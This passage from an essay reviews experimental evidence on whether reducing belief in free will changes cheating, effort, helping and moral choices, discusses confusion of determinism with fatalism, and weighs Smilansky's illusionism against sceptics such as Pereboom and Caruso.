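The first row includes cheating and counts unwillingness to help as antisocial. It is the only row whose average is clearly different from zero, and even there the large effects came from small experiments, while big ones tended to find no effect. We would expect this pattern if researchers and journals favour positive results. Suppose a text has no effect and 100 teams each test it in a small experiment. A few will find a large effect by luck, and if only those few publish, readers will see only small studies with large effects.

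To correct for this, Genschow and colleagues fitted a line relating the size of each experiment's effect to its imprecision, then used it to estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would find. They used two methods, one that tends to correct too much and one that tends to correct too little, and both gave an effect of zero for all four kinds of behaviour. These corrections are unreliable when there are few experiments, as there are for cheating, conformity and punishment, so the zeros don't prove there is no effect.

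Genschow and colleagues also tested 49 significant results together, on outcomes ranging from gratitude to risk-taking, to see whether their p-values looked like those of real effects. They found some evidence that at least one of the effects was real, but in the main analysis that evidence disappeared when they removed the most significant result.

The experiments could hardly have detected a small effect anyway. Suppose belief in free will has a correlation of 0.2 with effort, entirely because the belief increases effort. A text that lowers the belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then lower effort by only about 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 4,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting that, and these averaged about 90. So they are strong evidence that reading a few pages of Crick doesn't make people much worse, but weak evidence about the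 effects of believing in determinism for 20 years.

### Work, study, persistence and helping

The studies that come closest to measuring effort mostly compare people who already hold different beliefs about free will. *Automatic or controlled* cites studies of this kind by Stillman and colleagues and by Feldman and colleagues, which suggest that people who believe in free will do better at work and in academic settings. Li and colleagues (2018) found that this belief predicted perseverance with long-term goals among Chinese adolescents.

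In *Examining the Relationship Between Free Will Belief and Job Crafting in Nurses*, Wen and Wang (2025) asked 274 Chinese nurses how much they reshaped their own jobs, for example by changing their tasks or finding more purpose in their work. Nurses who believed more strongly in free will reported doing this more (a correlation of 0.26). After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, experience and personality, the link shrank to 0.11, on a scale where the figure for conscientiousness was 0.45.

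They then asked 435 nurses whether our universe is more like one in which earlier events completely cause everything or one in which human decisions are an exception. The 99 who chose the first scored 3.23 out of 5 for reshaping their jobs, and the rest scored 3.38.

These nurses may try slightly less because they are determinists. But the influence could run the other way, since a nurse whose initiative gets results may come to feel that people control their lives. Wen and Wang also point out that their questionnaire asked whether people have complete control over their decisions and actions, which is close to asking about self-control. All the nurses rated their own initiative, and nobody checked their ratings against what they did on the ward.

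The evidence on helping has a similar problem. In 2009, Baumeister and colleagues reported that disbelief in free will made people less helpful. FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication of that work and counts it as successful because people's belief in free will again correlated with their willingness to help. But that replication, *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* (2023), also measured belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, and found that it predicted helping better. Texts like Crick's weaken belief in dualism about as much as belief in free will, according to Genschow and colleagues. So even if such a text did make people less helpful, the cause might be their weaker belief in dualism.

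People usually slow down after making an error in a quick task, which psychologists take as a sign that they are adjusting their control. One team reported that a text against free will reduced this slowing. Eben and colleagues (2020) later used the same task in *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will* and lowered belief in free will by about as much, but people still slowed down after their errors as usual.

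The most relevant new experiment suggests the opposite. In *Free will and trolley dilemmas*, Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo (2026) gave Venezuelan students 25 minutes to read either a simplified version of Crick's argument or a neutral text about the brain, then 20 minutes to summarise it. They ran three studies, each with 88 students and a different imaginary case.

| What the student would have to do | Said yes after Crick's argument | Said yes after neutral text |
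|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five | 33 of 44 | 41 of 44 |
| Push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save five | 7 of 44 | 9 of 44 |
| Ruin expensive shoes to save a drowning child | 38 of 44 | 44 of 44 |

The differences for the lever and the child were significant (p = 0.039 and p = 0.026). Andrade and colleagues call this "moral inertia" and suggest that students who had read that everything unfolds from earlier causes were less inclined to step in. If they are right, this is what people who worry about determinism fear.

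The evidence is fragile, though. The result about the child depends on six students who did not agree to save her. If one of them had agreed, the p-value would have been about 0.055. A common correction for running three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, which neither result reaches. Andrade and colleagues did not check whether the text had changed the students' beliefs, and no one had to carry out a rescue. The study deserves to be repeated with more people, but its result doesn't outweigh the earlier failures. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian describe the harmful effects on behaviour as apparently "fragile and context-dependent" in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* (2026).

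### What people hear in the word "determined"

Even if the effect were reliable, it would be unclear whether belief in determinism or belief in fatalism caused it, because readers who confuse the two may give up only because they have accepted fatalism.

The philosophers Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray studied a related mistake, the idea that determinism would leave people's wants and decisions with no effect, and called it "bypassing". They described a determined universe to participants and asked whether anyone there could be free and responsible. They also asked whether participants agreed with several statements, including that a person's wants and decisions have no effect on what she ends up doing. Participants who denied freedom and responsibility tended to agree with these statements, and those who rejected the statements were more likely to think that someone in that universe could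 be responsible.

Nahmias and Murray concluded that many people who seem to think determinism rules out free will have misunderstood determinism. These people imagine causes that move a person's body without involving her mind, much as the current carries d'Holbach's swimmer.

Their critics thought they had the order wrong, since a correlation between two answers doesn't show which one led to the other. The critics compared statistical models of the data and found more support for the reverse order, in which people first judge that nobody is free in a determined universe and then conclude that decisions have no effect there. They suggested that people think a decision has to be undetermined to be a decision at all, so a determined universe contains no decisions that could have effects. If so, people's answers come from a demanding idea of what a decision is, not from a misunderstanding of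 determinism.

Later work made the problem look worse. Nadelhoffer and colleagues told people about John and his French fries, and most of them misread the description. Readers who think that John's wants do nothing, or that he would get the fries whatever he tried, might be discouraged from trying, but readers who think that several futures are still open have no reason to be. An average over all these readers may hide opposite reactions.

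Not everyone thinks researchers should try to correct the mistakes. The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism* (2025) argues that the answers reveal a real belief that nothing like normal human agency would be possible in a determined universe. If participants said that abortion sends the fetus's soul to hell, the writer says, we might think they were badly wrong, but we shouldn't rewrite the study until they stopped saying it. Sam Murray, who worked on the French fries experiments, replied that participants' answers about determinism are inconsistent, so it is unclear that they reveal any settled belief.

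Which account is right matters less for questions about effort, because on either one, many people think that wants and decisions would have no effect in a determined universe. Convincing them that they live in one gives them a reason to stop trying, but a better explanation of determinism could remove that reason.

### Texts that may teach fatalism

The texts in these experiments don't include that explanation. In his passage, Crick calls free will an illusion and a side effect of how the mind is built, and readers could easily infer that choosing does nothing. One of the statements Vohs and Schooler gave a group of students to strengthen their belief in free will was that avoiding temptation requires it. Anyone who believed that and then stopped believing in free will would conclude that they couldn't avoid temptation. A determinist would say that people avoid temptation all the time, for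 example by leaving the biscuits at the shop.

Vohs and Schooler included belief in fate in their questionnaire, and their texts didn't change it. But in the 13 experiments that Genschow and colleagues found with a later version of that questionnaire, the texts raised belief in fate by 0.13 standard deviations. In experiments using the same later version, the texts lowered belief in free will by 0.12 standard deviations and raised belief in scientific determinism by 0.40. So the texts seem to have increased fatalism slightly, by about as much as they reduced belief in free will.

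Vohs and Schooler also cite a study that fits this explanation. Mueller and Dweck told some ten-year-olds that they had done well on a task because they were clever, and others that it was because they had worked hard. All the children then failed at a much harder task. On a third task, the children praised for being clever put in less effort than the others and enjoyed it less. They had apparently concluded that the harder problems were beyond them and that there was no point in trying.

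The belief that reduced effort in this example was fatalism, not determinism. The children who gave up thought their ability would decide the result however hard they tried. A determinist can tell a child that hard work causes success, and that praise for hard work is one of its causes.

A better experiment would use at least three texts, including Crick's passage and a neutral one. The third would say just as firmly that earlier causes determine everything, but would explain that a person's thinking and effort are among those causes, with examples like the woman who recovers because she calls a doctor. The researchers would check what each reader had understood, then measure something like how long people persist with a hard puzzle or how much of their payment they give away. If only Crick's readers tried or gave less than the neutral group, the likely cause would be the passage's fatalism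 or its attack on free will. If readers of the third text did too, belief in determinism itself would be a more serious worry. The experiment would need thousands of people and would ideally follow them for months.

### Whether to tell people

Smilansky calls his view illusionism. He agrees with hard determinists that nobody has the kind of free will that would make them ultimately responsible for what they do. He also agrees with compatibilists that the everyday difference between a thief and someone who steals under a compulsion is real and important. But he doubts that this difference can support everything people base on free will, such as pride in their achievements or remorse for what they have done. One danger he sees is that people would learn to look back at their failures and tell themselves that they couldn't have done otherwise. He proposes that society leave alone the false belief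 most people already have, not that anyone invent one.

The cheating experiments once looked like evidence for Smilansky's prediction. They no longer provide much support for it, but their failure doesn't refute it either. He predicts what would happen in a society where most people have permanently lost their belief in free will, and the experiments show what happens soon after someone reads a short text. *A meta-analysis of many studies shows no long-term consequences of giving up* (2022), on Why Evolution Is True, overstates the evidence in its headline, since Genschow and colleagues say that repeated exposure might still matter.

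Sceptics such as Pereboom and Caruso reply that losing the belief in free will could make people better. If people stopped thinking that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, they might want revenge less, and if they stopped thinking that the poor deserve to be poor, they might do more to help them. Walton and colleagues surveyed 8,917 people in 44 countries and found that those with a stronger belief in free will wanted harsher punishment for everyday wrongs, such as keeping too much change. The link was small, with each standard deviation of belief associated with about 0.11 standard deviations of punitiveness, but it remained after controlling for age, gender, religion and politics. Walton and colleagues also cite their own experiments, in which weakening the belief made people more forgiving but didn't necessarily make them see wrongdoers as less accountable.

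Sceptics who dismiss the studies that found more cheating can't consistently rely on equally small ones that found more mercy. The survey is correlational, and when Genschow and colleagues combined the experiments on punishment, they found no reliable effect. Reading a text against free will changed professional judges' beliefs but not their judgements.

Another reply doesn't depend on showing that disbelief in free will has good effects. Why Evolution Is True's *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating* (2013) compares the argument that denying free will is bad for society with the argument that religious creationists use against evolution. The comparison is fair against anyone who infers that people have free will because denying it would be bad, a kind of argument Hume complained about. But Smilansky thinks belief in free will is false and useful, so his critics have to show either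 that it is less useful than he thinks or that people should know the truth anyway.

Smilansky's case for leaving the illusion of free will alone is weaker for effort than for pride or remorse. People who think determinism makes trying useless are mistaken, and the way to correct them is to explain determinism more fully. Keeping quiet would leave them to come across the idea by themselves, as many people do in adolescence, without learning that their own efforts are among the causes. Smilansky could still say that someone who fully understands this would take less pride in her work and might do less of it as a result, but nobody has tested that.
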